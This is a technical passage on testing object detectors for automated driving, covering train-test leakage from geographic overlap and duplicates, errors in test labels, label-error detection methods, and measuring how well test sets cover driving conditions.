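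Splitting by drive keeps every encounter in a single set but leaves far fewer independent units. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), KITTI's usual 3,769 validation frames come from only 45 drives, and dividing those between choosing settings and final testing leaves 21 for the test. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026) splits a radar dataset by sequence, with every weather condition in both sets. The 5,903 test frames come from 14 sequences.

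Splitting recordings by date resembles real use, since the detector will only process scenes from after its training. But the test then covers only certain seasons, which may be easier or harder than the rest. In Cityscapes, a collection of street images, a neural network scored 3.8 percentage points better on test images from the end of the year than on the whole test set.

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) explains that each city in the dataset belongs to only one set, and that the sets are balanced by region, population and time of year. This split by city is the strictest of the five, but it needs recordings from many cities. With only two or three, the test results would depend on the peculiarities of one city as much as on the detector's ability.

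### How a growing fleet runs out of unseen streets

Splitting recordings by place becomes harder as a fleet collects more data, because its cars leave fewer streets unrecorded. If the drives were spread over a city at random, about 5% of the streets (e⁻³) would be unrecorded after an average of three passes per street, and less than 1% after five. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, put the supervised driving behind Tesla's data collection at more than 9 billion miles. That is enough to cover every public road in the United States about 2,000 times, although the company presumably keeps sensor data from only a small part of that driving.

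The streets that remain are also a poor sample, since cars use main roads far more than side streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark for planning software, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. It later compared models on 7,941 scenes outside the training data. Only 1,172 of these were in places where no training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Just 41 of the 1,172 were in Las Vegas, which supplies a third of the original test scenes, so a test on the remaining streets would hardly cover the city.

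Developers can avoid this by choosing the test areas before the fleet starts collecting and removing every recording made there from the training set. Further driving then adds no recordings of the test areas to the training set, but the detector never learns from those areas, including any rare objects recorded there. Developers also have to keep the areas fixed. One engineer whom Babu and colleagues interviewed traced leakage to constantly re-splitting the data. If developers draw a new split whenever data arrive and continue training from the old weights, the detector has already learned from part of its new test set.

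### The evidence from map prediction

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) measured the overlap in two of the datasets described earlier. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%. The cars returned to the same streets, so the sets overlap even though no sequence appears in more than one of them. The thousand nuScenes scenes cover only about 5 square kilometres.

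Lilja and colleagues studied the effect on online mapping, in which a model uses the car's sensors to predict the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it. They drew new boundaries by hand within the same cities, keeping a similar mix of neighbourhoods in each set. This cut the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2. They also made a harder split that tests on whole cities or districts missing from the training set. They trained and tested the same methods on each split. The table shows results for MapTRv2, the best camera method on nuScenes, in mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision averaged over all classes, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

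| | Original split | New areas, same cities | New cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

In the first comparison, the methods lost more than 35 points on average on nuScenes, and MapTRv2 lost 46.5. On Argoverse 2, which covers over three times the area, the average loss was more than 12 points. The methods had evidently memorised streets. One model trained on the original split correctly drew a road edge that was hidden in every camera image.

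Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, with roughly the same number of training steps. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where the test streets overlap with the training streets, but by at most 0.7 points on the separate areas.

A later mapping paper, *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), reports a similar gap within a single validation set. When predicting a map of 100 by 50 metres, its system scores 90.1 mAP on nuScenes validation scenes inside the area covered by training and 39.3 on those outside it. The system also receives aerial photographs, so on familiar streets it gets the same overhead image it was trained with, which probably widens the gap.

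A tester can't assume the same losses for an object detector, since pedestrians, unlike lane markings, move. Lilja and colleagues consider the original splits fair for object detection because separating recordings by time keeps the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in both the training and test sets. This argument is convincing for moving traffic, but less so for parked cars or for false positives caused by fixed objects, because a detector may learn that a particular litter bin isn't a person.

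The evidence from planning software is mixed. Poh and colleagues trained models that turn sensor data directly into a driving path, once on NAVSIM's original split and once on a geographically separate one, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. The versions trained on the separate split scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale, mostly because they left the road or came too close to other objects. A model that receives no sensor data, and so cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For the planner with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points in places where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere.

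Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from a planner's training data, and its score did not drop on a benchmark that includes artificially redrawn scenes. But when Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other planners, both planners' scores in Pittsburgh fell by about 11 points. Memorizing a place may help less when the images are redrawn, but detector tests mostly use unaltered recordings.

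In both studies, the methods ranked in roughly the same order on the old and new splits. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* also notes that leakage does not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong model. A leaky test may therefore be good enough to pick the better of two detectors, but not to show that either misses fewer than 1 object in 10,000.

### Leakage measured in object detection

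*UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) measured how location affects lidar detectors, using recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. The detector scored 38.2 mAP on new recordings of intersections in its training data, but averaged only 24.2 on an intersection absent from that data. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 13.1 to 5.6.

Leakage probably explains only part of this drop. The detectors in the second test were trained on only two intersections, and traffic varies across the three intersections from about 78 to 129 objects per frame. Roadside sensors also record the same background all the time, so a detector can rely on that background more than it could in a moving car.

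In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) deliberately leaked test images into the training set. They used Cirrus, a dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences from different places in Silicon Valley. They first trained YOLOv7, a popular camera detector, on five sequences and tested it on the other two. Then they replaced some of the training images with a random 10% of the test images, trained again, and continued in steps of 10%. They repeated each step ten times with different images and averaged the results.

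| Test images leaked | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.1% | 48.6 |
| 10% | 43.7% | 59.5 |
| 20% | 37.2% | 70.1 |
| 50% | 32.0% | 76.0 |
| 100% | 20.0% | 83.5 |

Copying the first 10% of the test frames into the training data also helped the detector find objects in the other frames. If it had found every object in the copied frames but missed as many as before in the rest, the overall miss rate would have fallen only to about 48%. It fell to 43.7%, probably because the other frames came from the same two sequences and often showed the same objects.

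The leakage that Babu and colleagues then reported in KITTI came from their own split of the dataset. They put the first 5,231 labelled images in the training set and the last 2,250 in the test set. KITTI's image numbers do not follow the order of the drives, so this is effectively a random split by frame. The more common KITTI split, with 3,712 training and 3,769 validation images, does not put images from the same drive in both sets.

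They also propose a way to detect hidden leakage. They deliberately add another 10% or 20% of the test images to the training data, and suspect that leakage already existed if mAP rises by less than 5% at either step. On KITTI, the first step raised mAP only from 85.2 to 85.6. However, mAP would also rise only slightly if the detector already did well because the test set was easy, so this method can't distinguish an easy test set from a leaky one.

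Leakage can also enter through a component trained for another purpose. In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2020), Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues studied detectors that estimate the distance of every pixel in a camera image and then search the resulting 3D points for objects. The distance estimator's training set came from a different KITTI split and included 1,226 of the 3,769 detection validation images (32.5%). One such detector scored 31.6 for easily visible cars on the validation images but 14.0 on the official test set. Detectors without a separate distance estimator typically lost 3 to 5 points between the two.

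Simonelli and colleagues then retrained the distance estimator without any image taken within 200 metres of a detection image. The validation score fell to 20.8 and the test score to 10.9, still about 10 points apart. They suspect that similar-looking streets caused the remaining gap. *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?* (2021) removed images within 50 metres to reduce the same overlap, which may not have been enough.

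How strictly testers need to separate test data from training data depends on where the car will drive. If a robotaxi will operate only on streets its fleet has recorded, training on those streets will also help its detector in service, so testers can use recordings of the same streets from later dates. Those recordings still need to show road users who are not in the training data, and some need to show streets that have changed since training. A car that customers can take anywhere needs to be tested in places, and preferably cities, that are missing from the training set.

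### Searching for duplicates

Even a careful split needs checking, because the records may be wrong and developers may have added data from other companies or public datasets. If the recordings have GPS positions, the easiest check is to measure the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame. A threshold of five metres is useful for measuring overlap, but a gap that small would not prevent it, because cameras 40 metres apart can see the same parked van. The gap between training and test areas should be at least as wide as the maximum distance at which the tester scores objects.

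For recordings without positions, a tester has to compare the images. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when an image changes little. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023), in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, compute one in four steps:

1. Shrink the image.
2. Convert it into a 32 by 32 grid of numbers that describe patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine (a discrete cosine transform).
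3. Keep the 8 by 8 numbers for the broadest patterns.
4. Write a 1 for each number above their average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 bits.

The number of bits in which two hashes differ measures how different the images look. Adimoolam and colleagues counted two images as a match only if their hashes were identical, and found that 93% of the validation images in a popular satellite dataset were also in its training set. Babu and colleagues allowed matching hashes to differ by up to 10 bits in their KITTI experiment. They found about 27,000 matching pairs across their KITTI split and 47 across the original Cirrus split, but acknowledge that they did little to justify the limit of 10.

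Hashing is fast enough for large collections. Adimoolam and colleagues needed 4 milliseconds per image, so hashing one camera's view in NVIDIA's public set at two frames per second, or 12.4 million images, would take about 14 hours. They report another 4 milliseconds per comparison, so comparing 10,000 test images with all 12.4 million, one pair at a time, would take almost 16 years. But a lookup table finds exact matches almost immediately. For near matches, a processor can compare roughly a billion pairs of 64-bit hashes a second, so that search would take a few minutes.

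False matches are harder to avoid at this scale. If the hashes were random, about one pair in 100 million would differ by 10 bits or fewer, so there would be more than 1,000 false matches among these 124 billion pairs. The real number would be far higher, because most driving images have road at the bottom and sky at the top, which makes their hashes much more alike than random ones. The false matches that Adimoolam and colleagues found were blank images in one satellite dataset and low-contrast views of water or grassland in a set of aerial photographs. Fog and unlit roads would probably cause the same problem in driving data, because they also leave little detail in the image.

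Comparing images with a trained neural network can reveal copies that a hash misses. A network such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared these lists by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They chose their similarity thresholds using 5,000 photographs and altered versions of them, such as cropped, rotated or recoloured copies.

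| Minimum similarity | Unchanged copies found | Altered copies found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100% | 8% | none |
| 0.95 | 100% | 16% | at most 2 in 10 million pairs |

Ramos and colleagues accepted many missed copies to keep false matches rare, so their leakage figures are probably too low. The false match rate at 0.95 could still produce about 26,000 false matches in the NVIDIA example, and more if driving scenes resemble each other more than the photographs in their study did. The lists for 12.4 million images would take up about 25 gigabytes, compared with 0.1 gigabytes for hashes. For very large collections, Ramos and colleagues used Faiss, a program that builds an index to avoid comparing every pair.

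Both methods can miss a match between recordings of the same street filmed in opposite directions. One of the engineers in the 2026 interviews had found leakage between such recordings, although their images did not look alike. A tester who finds a match before training should usually remove the training image rather than the test image. If the match is false, this loses one training example, whereas removing test images would leave the test with too few ordinary scenes. Removing the whole drive from the training data is safer, because its other frames may show the same objects.

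### Detectors built on models with unknown training data

All these checks require access to the training data, which a tester often doesn't have. Many developers start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has trained on a much larger collection of images, and then train it further on driving data. OpenAI, for example, has never published the images it used to train CLIP. Abbaspour and colleagues describe driving systems built on models that combine vision and language, and labelling software that uses the pretrained model SAM2. The same unknown images can therefore influence both a detector and the labels used to score it.

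Test recordings available online may be among those images. Ramos and colleagues searched large training collections, including LAION (407 million web images), for images from several standard benchmarks. They found leaked images from every benchmark, usually below 3% for identical images and up to 10% when they included near-identical ones. Leakage generally raised scores in the classification and image search tasks they tested. They didn't test any driving datasets, so the rates for nuScenes or KITTI could be much lower or higher.

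Model makers sometimes run such a search themselves. Ramos and colleagues report that OpenAI found overlaps of up to 21.5% between CLIP's training data and common test sets. Developers who publish these checks often conclude that the effect on scores is minimal, but outsiders usually can't repeat the search.

Test images in the training data can inflate a detector's score even without their object labels. In the KITTI case, the distance estimator had been trained on the validation images' distances but not on their labelled objects, and the detector's validation score was still far too high. Pretraining images seldom come with the object labels used in a driving test, which may limit the inflation.

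A tester can ask which collections went into the pretrained model and search the public ones for the test recordings. For collections that are not public, the best protection is to record new drives after the model's training data were collected and keep them off the internet. OpenAI found no overlap between CLIP's training data and test sets made after those data were collected. The tester can also score the detector on both the new drives and an older public test set with similar roads, weather and traffic. A much higher miss rate on the new drives suggests leakage in the old set, although the new drives may be harder. New drives cannot contain copies of old images, but the model may have been trained on photographs and dashcam videos of the same streets from the web.

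## Labelling the test recordings and measuring the errors in the labels

A tester cannot score a detector on new recordings until somebody has labelled them. An omitted label in the training set is one poor example among millions, but in the test set it directly changes the result. If a pedestrian has no label, the tester can't count a miss when the detector fails to find her, and counts a false positive when it finds her.

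### People, offline models and reference sensors

When people label by hand, one annotator draws a box around each object and another checks it. To save time, annotators often draw boxes only in selected frames, called keyframes, and software adds the boxes in the frames between them. Daniel Rödler of understand.ai, which sells labelling software, says in *Training Data-Hungry AI Algorithms* (Mobility Engineering Technology) that this is difficult for objects that appear or disappear between two keyframes. Distant objects also take a long time to place in three dimensions, because the lidar records few points on them.

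An offline model is a detector that labels recordings after the drive. It can spend much longer on each frame than the detector in the car, which has only a fraction of a second, and it can also use later frames, which the in-car detector doesn't have yet. If a child steps out from behind a van, the offline model can find her once she is in full view and follow her back to the first frame she appears in, where only her arm is visible. Its labels should be more complete than the in-car detector's output, but Rödler still considers automatic detection too unreliable to use without manual review.

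A tester can also fit reference sensors to the car for the test. Rödler describes a rooftop box with a camera and a lidar, on a car whose own system uses a camera and radar. People or offline models still have to turn the reference recordings into labels, but they can use a sensor that the system under test doesn't have. At night, for example, the lidar can measure the position of a pedestrian who barely shows up in either camera. The box helps less with a pedestrian behind a parked van, because the van usually blocks its view too.

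### What labelling costs

Rödler estimates the labour needed to check such a system over 300,000 km. At an average of 45 km/h, the drive takes about 6,700 hours. With ten lidar frames a second and 30 objects in each frame, annotators have about 7.2 billion objects to label. At 2.5 seconds per object, including review and correction, this takes 5 million working hours, or about 950 people working for three years. The calculation is a vendor's hypothetical example based on round numbers. Even if software labelled 95% of the objects, people would still have to label 360 million.

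Two inputs to this estimate could easily be different. At the nuScenes rate of two labelled frames a second, 190 people would be enough, and the test would lose little evidence, because extra frames of the same encounter add almost none. But 2.5 seconds per object is very short for careful labelling, and is presumably possible only if software draws most of the boxes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) recorded how long annotators took to relabel KITTI, which works out at almost a minute per object. At that speed, Rödler's project would need more than 20,000 people.

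### How many objects the labels omit

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled images from KITTI, Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. They divided the work into small tasks:

1. For each image and class, three annotators in turn mark objects with a point. Each sees the earlier points and adds any that are missing, including doubtful ones.
2. Two annotators in turn draw or correct a box around each marked object.
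3. At least 11 annotators vote on the class of each box. The shares of the votes form a soft label, such as 0.8 for pedestrian and 0.2 for cyclist.

Experts then looked for remaining omissions and removed duplicate boxes. The annotators worked for 5,000 hours at 4.50 euros an hour, which cost 22,500 euros in total. For the Cityscapes training images, they only added objects to the existing labels.

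Experts measured how much each set of labels omitted by searching a sample of images for every visible object and counting those without a label.

| Dataset | Images searched | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 600 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 600 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 600 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 500 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Only one expert searched each image, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

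The KITTI figure exaggerates the original annotators' mistakes. They deliberately left objects in some regions unlabelled and marked the regions "don't care" so that testers would ignore them, but the experts counted every visible object there as a missing label. Penquitt and colleagues also compared the old and new KITTI labels under narrower definitions. The next table gives the number of missing labels as a percentage of the 39,597 original labels.

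| Objects counted | Whole image | Without the ignored regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, soft label at least 0.5 | 57.4% | 16.8% |
| At least 25 pixels tall, soft label at least 0.8 | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, soft label at least 0.8 | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The right definition depends on the claim under test. In images from KITTI's camera, a person 1.75 metres tall is about 40 pixels tall at a distance of 32 metres and 25 pixels tall at 50 metres. The middle row is the closest match for a claim about pedestrians within 50 metres. Its figure of 3.3% covers all classes and is more than 300 times a tolerable miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

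The new labels also omit objects that the original annotators had found. In KITTI, 849 of the original boxes matched no new box, and reviewers accepted 594 of them as real objects. Adding most of those 594 reduced the share of missing objects from 11.6% to 10.6%.

### How the labels change the scores

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both sets of labels. For KITTI and Cityscapes, they had trained three of the detectors on the original labels. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a user names and were not trained on these labels. The table shows mean average precision.

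| Detector | Trained on the original labels | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | yes | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8 | yes | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | no | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World | no | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT | no | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

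They conclude that the ranking of the detectors stays largely stable. This is true for the two photograph collections, where only neighbours in the ranking change places, but not for KITTI, where Grounding DINO rises from fourth place, 49 points behind the leader, to first, 12 points ahead. The other two open-vocabulary detectors remain behind the trained ones. On Cityscapes, Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to second.

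The trained detectors had learned KITTI's labelling conventions as well as its objects. When Penquitt and colleagues trained the same three designs on the new labels instead, they scored 27.5 to 34.1 points higher against the new labels and 36.3 to 44.0 points lower against the original ones. Small objects can't explain the whole difference, because RT-DETR's score for large objects also fell, from 80.2 on the original labels to 44.4 on the new ones. The two sets of labels probably also differ in where boxes end and how annotators assign classes. For instance, the number of people labelled as sitting in the validation images rose from 40 to 229, and the mean score gives this small class as much weight as cars.

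A detector that scores high on KITTI's original labels therefore does so partly because it follows the same conventions. Testers should decide which objects need a label based on the claim they are testing, and write this down before annotators start. If they copy the training set's rules instead, they will not notice when those rules leave out people the car must avoid.

### Objects that annotators disagree about

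An ordinary label gives an object one class and doesn't record the annotators' uncertainty. A soft label keeps their votes, so it shows how much they disagreed and about what. If six of 11 annotators choose pedestrian and five choose cyclist, all 11 agree that the box contains a person. If the other five answer "can't solve" instead, the box may not contain anyone. A tester with soft labels can therefore treat the first object as definitely a person, even though the vote on its class was close.

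To calculate a miss rate, the tester still has to decide which doubtful objects to count. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall and outside the ignored regions, they found 228 overlooked in the original labels that had a soft label of at least 0.5, but only 97 that had a soft label of at least 0.8. Across all their definitions, the number ranged from 42 to 683.

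A high threshold can make a detector look better than it is, because it excludes objects that annotators disagree about. These tend to include people in the dark or half behind a car, whom detectors also tend to miss. A high threshold can also exclude objects that are clear to experts. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues asked three experts to rate about 200 KITTI objects, half of them with soft labels below 0.5. Of the 110 objects that the experts on average considered clear, 36 had a soft label below 0.75. Testers can show the effect of the threshold by reporting the miss rate at two values, such as 0.5 and 0.8.

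### When the detector and the labels miss the same person

Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in a test. The detector misses 100 of them, so its true miss rate is 1%. The labels omit 400 pedestrians, including 80 of the 100 that the detector misses.

| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 9,580 | 320 | 9,900 |
| Missed | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

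The tester can score the detector only on the labelled pedestrians. The detector misses 20 of these 9,600, so the measured miss rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

The 400 omissions wouldn't matter if they were unrelated to the detector's misses. The detector would then miss about 1% of each group, or four of the 400 unlabelled pedestrians and 96 of the 9,600 labelled ones, and the labelled pedestrians alone would give the correct miss rate of 1%. The number of omitted labels is therefore less important than how many of the unlabelled pedestrians the detector also misses.

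Checking disagreements between the detector and the labels doesn't correct the miss rate. A reviewer who checks the false positives can find and label the 320 unlabelled pedestrians that the detector reported. The labels then include 9,920 of the 10,000 pedestrians, but the measured miss rate is still 0.2%. The other 80 pedestrians were neither labelled nor detected, so the reviewer has no disagreement to check.

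Machine labels are likely to share many of the detector's errors. If the offline model uses the same camera recording as the detector, both will find it hard to detect a person in a dark coat at night. Training both on the same archive increases the overlap in their errors, as it does for two redundant detectors, and using separate archives may reduce it only a little. The risk is greater still when the offline model also labels the detector's training set, because the detector then learns to miss the people the model missed.

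Manual review removes only some of these shared errors. Correcting a box the software has drawn is easy, but finding a person the software missed requires searching the whole image. Reviewers also tend to accept suggestions. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class for Cityscapes objects, that class received 89% of the votes on average, compared with 83% without the suggestion. For kitchen objects in COCO, the figures were 90% with the suggestion and 73% without it. They found no such bias for KITTI. Voting without a suggestion took about twice as long.

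Human labels, too, can share a detector's errors, because people and detectors both have trouble with small or partly hidden pedestrians. In the 2025 pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues identified 330 pedestrians whom the original annotators had overlooked or boxed badly, counting only those at least 25 pixels tall with soft labels above 0.8. The detector YOLOX found 186 of them, and Cascade R-CNN found 260. When the count included smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the label errors remained undiscovered.

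### Searching for label errors

Several programs search for label errors so that people need to check only the most suspicious places. Most compare the labels with the output of a detector. The simplest method lists the detector's boxes that match no label, in order of the detector's confidence, highest first. MetaDetect uses a second model to estimate which of these boxes are correct. ObjectLab scores the label quality of each image, and this score can be used to move boxes from badly labelled images up the list.

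*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2023) introduced loss inspection, which looks for label errors using the loss, a number that measures how far a detector's output is from the labels. Training makes the loss small for most objects, so an unusually high loss suggests that the label may be wrong.

Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested all four methods on the real errors their relabelling had revealed. The table shows the results for KITTI, with each method set to its best balance between precision (the share of its suggestions that were real errors) and recall (the share of the real errors it found). The columns for large, clear errors include only objects at least 40 pixels tall with soft labels of at least 0.8.

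| Method | All errors: precision | All errors: recall | Large, clear errors: precision | Large, clear errors: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 57% | 62% | 20% | 49% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 23% | 28% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% | 5% | 14% |

Loss inspection used a different detector from the other three methods, so the comparison is not entirely fair to it. None of the methods found even half of the large, clear errors at these settings. Checking every unmatched box, however low its confidence, found practically all the errors, but fewer than 2% of the boxes revealed an error.

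These methods are better at finding artificial errors than real ones. Schubert and colleagues planted errors in BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam recordings, and loss inspection found them more reliably than any method they compared it with. When they used it to look for real errors and checked its 200 strongest suggestions for each dataset, only 15.5% were correct for BDD100K and 47.5% for KITTI. Of the 96 errors they found in KITTI, 75 were labels for objects that were not visible, usually because something like a bus had moved in front of them, and none was a missing label. When they restricted the search to unlabelled objects, 61% of the suggestions for COCO and 71.5% of those for Pascal VOC were correct.

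Artificial errors are probably easier to find than real ones because researchers delete labels at random, including many for large objects in plain view, whereas real annotators mostly overlook small and half-hidden objects. The method in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) may have the same problem. The researchers deleted labels, changed classes and added labels for nonexistent objects, then trained a network to find these changes from the image, the altered labels and another model's predictions. They report 459 real label errors in Cityscapes, but in that dataset they altered only labels for objects of at least 800 pixels in area, so the network was not trained to find missing labels for smaller objects.

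Correcting the labels can also introduce errors. In the pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found that the quickest check, in which 11 people judged whether a box contained a pedestrian, took 38 seconds per box and introduced several hundred errors. The low-quality procedures added more errors than they removed. The most careful procedure took 125 seconds per box and asked separately whether the object was a real person and what the person was doing.

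Testers need an independent audit to find people whom both the detector and the labels miss. Annotators label a random sample of encounters, preferably with reference sensors, without seeing the existing labels or the detector's output. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, an audit of 1,000 would include about eight of the 80 shared misses, enough to show that the 0.2% figure is too low. For a limit of 1 miss in 10,000, the audit must be as large as the test itself, because testers again need about 30,000 encounters without a shared miss to show that shared misses alone don't exceed the limit.

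### Estimating the miss rate without labels

Berk and co-authors proposed estimating the reliability of a car's sensors without reference labels, by comparing the reports of several sensors that observe the same objects. In the simplest version, a tester takes the pedestrians that a lidar detector reports and calculates what share of them the camera detector also reports. If the two detectors miss people independently and the lidar detector reports only real people, this share estimates the camera detector's recall for all pedestrians. Because the method needs no labels, a fleet could repeat the calculation over millions of kilometres.

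Here the lidar detector's output replaces the labels, so misses shared by both detectors cause the same error. If the lidar detector misses 400 of the 10,000 pedestrians and the camera detector misses 80 of the same people, the estimated miss rate is again 0.2% instead of 1%. False reports from the lidar detector have the opposite effect. If it also reports 100 pedestrians who do not exist, and the camera detector correctly does not, the estimate rises to 1.2%.

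With three or more sensors, a statistical model can estimate the false reports and some of the correlation between the sensors' errors. But it relies on an assumption about how many people all the sensors miss, because those people leave no record in the data. Driving further makes the estimate more precise but doesn't test that assumption, so the tester still needs an independent audit.

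## Measuring which conditions and objects the test set covers

Even with good labels, a tester can't find a detector's weakness with fog or wheelchair users if the recordings contain neither. Given a list of conditions or objects, coverage is the share that appear often enough in the test set. To measure it, a tester needs the list, a minimum count for each item, and a tag on every encounter for each item that applies.

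### Turning the operational design domain into a list

An operational design domain usually starts as a description, such as "German city streets, up to 50 km/h, day and night, no snow". The tester breaks it down into attributes with a few possible values each, and adds attributes of the road users the detector has to find. ISO 34503, an international standard, sets out how to describe an operational design domain, and ISO 34504 lists matching tags. A list for pedestrians might look like this:

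| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | dry, wet road, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Place | main road, side street, junction, crossing, car park |
| Traffic | none, light, medium, dense, standing |
| Person | adult, child, wheelchair user, road worker, person with a pram |
| Posture | standing, walking, running, sitting, lying |
| Clothing | light, dark, patterned, reflective, costume |
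| Distance | under 15 m, 15–30 m, 30–50 m, 50–90 m, over 90 m |
| Part visible | all, three quarters, half, a quarter, less |
| Position | in the lane, next lane, kerb, pavement, between parked cars |

All encounters that share a value, such as pedestrians on unlit roads at night, form a slice of the test set. The tester should count encounters, because counting frames makes a slice look larger than it is. If rain and darkness were unrelated in nuScenes, about 900 of its labelled frames would show both, but these would come from only 22 or 23 scenes.

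Counting objects by a single attribute, such as distance, can expose a serious gap. In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz calculated that a car braking from 130 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. They counted the labelled objects at least that far away in six public datasets. ONCE, A2D2, Waymo Open and KITTI had no pedestrians at that distance, nuScenes had six and Lyft Level 5 had 55. Waymo Open has 12 million boxes, but its lidar data end at 75 metres, so more driving with the same setup would not add any pedestrians that far away.

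de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, combine such counts into one percentage. The tester chooses a minimum count n, counts each slice only up to n, adds the results and divides by n times the number of slices. With n = 100 and four slices of 5,000, 300, 40 and 0 encounters, coverage is (100 + 100 + 40 + 0) ÷ 400, or 60%. The extra 4,900 encounters in the largest slice do not raise it.

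They tried this on HighD, a collection of vehicle tracks from drone footage of German motorways, using ten kinds of traffic scenario and 18 tags. Every tag occurred at least ten times with every kind of scenario, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. But none of the tags describes weather or light, so coverage could be 100% even if every recording came from a sunny afternoon.

De Gelder and colleagues found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one of the ten scenarios on the list. Adding an eleventh, "no vehicle ahead", would raise this share to 100%. That is a reasonable addition on a motorway, but it shows that a broad category, such as "other pedestrian", can easily raise measured coverage without any new data.

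### Tagging more recordings than people can watch

People can tag a few thousand encounters by hand, but not a whole fleet's archive. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro. People first mark which of more than 90 kinds of traffic conflict occur in a small set of scenes, each about ten seconds long. A model that combines vision and language learns from these tags and then tags many more scenes. A much smaller model then learns to predict the tags from numbers that the car's perception software has already calculated.

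Wrong tags are a problem mainly for rare conditions. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user, and a tagging program finds all of them but also gives the tag to 1% of the other encounters. Among a million encounters, it will tag 100 wheelchair users and about 10,000 other people. The slice looks well covered although 99% of it is wrong, so someone has to check the tags of rare slices. That check won't find people whom the program failed to tag. This matters with a method like SCOUT, because the small model may have no information about a person whom the car's perception software missed.

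### Why testers count pairs and triples

Even when every value in the list occurs often, some combinations of values may be missing. The test set may contain many children and many unlit roads, but no child on an unlit road. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, far more than a tester can find examples of.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose checking only small groups of attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125. They form 120 groups of three with 125 combinations each, or 15,000 triples. (For their own example of 20 attributes with three values, Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 triples, but the correct number is 1,140 × 27 = 30,780.)

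Each encounter has a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs, and fewer than 100 well-chosen encounters can cover them all. A tester using recordings of ordinary traffic will need far more, because the rare pairs appear late or never.

Cheng and colleagues also let the tester rule out impossible combinations, such as a wheelchair user who is running. Without such rules, a program may suggest useless recordings. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), which applies the method to a program that recognises stop signs, mentions "sunny with snow and a rainbow" as a possible suggestion. The tester can also give important values a higher weight. If "child" and "unlit night" each have a weight of 3, the test set needs 3 × 3 = 9 examples of children on unlit roads at night.

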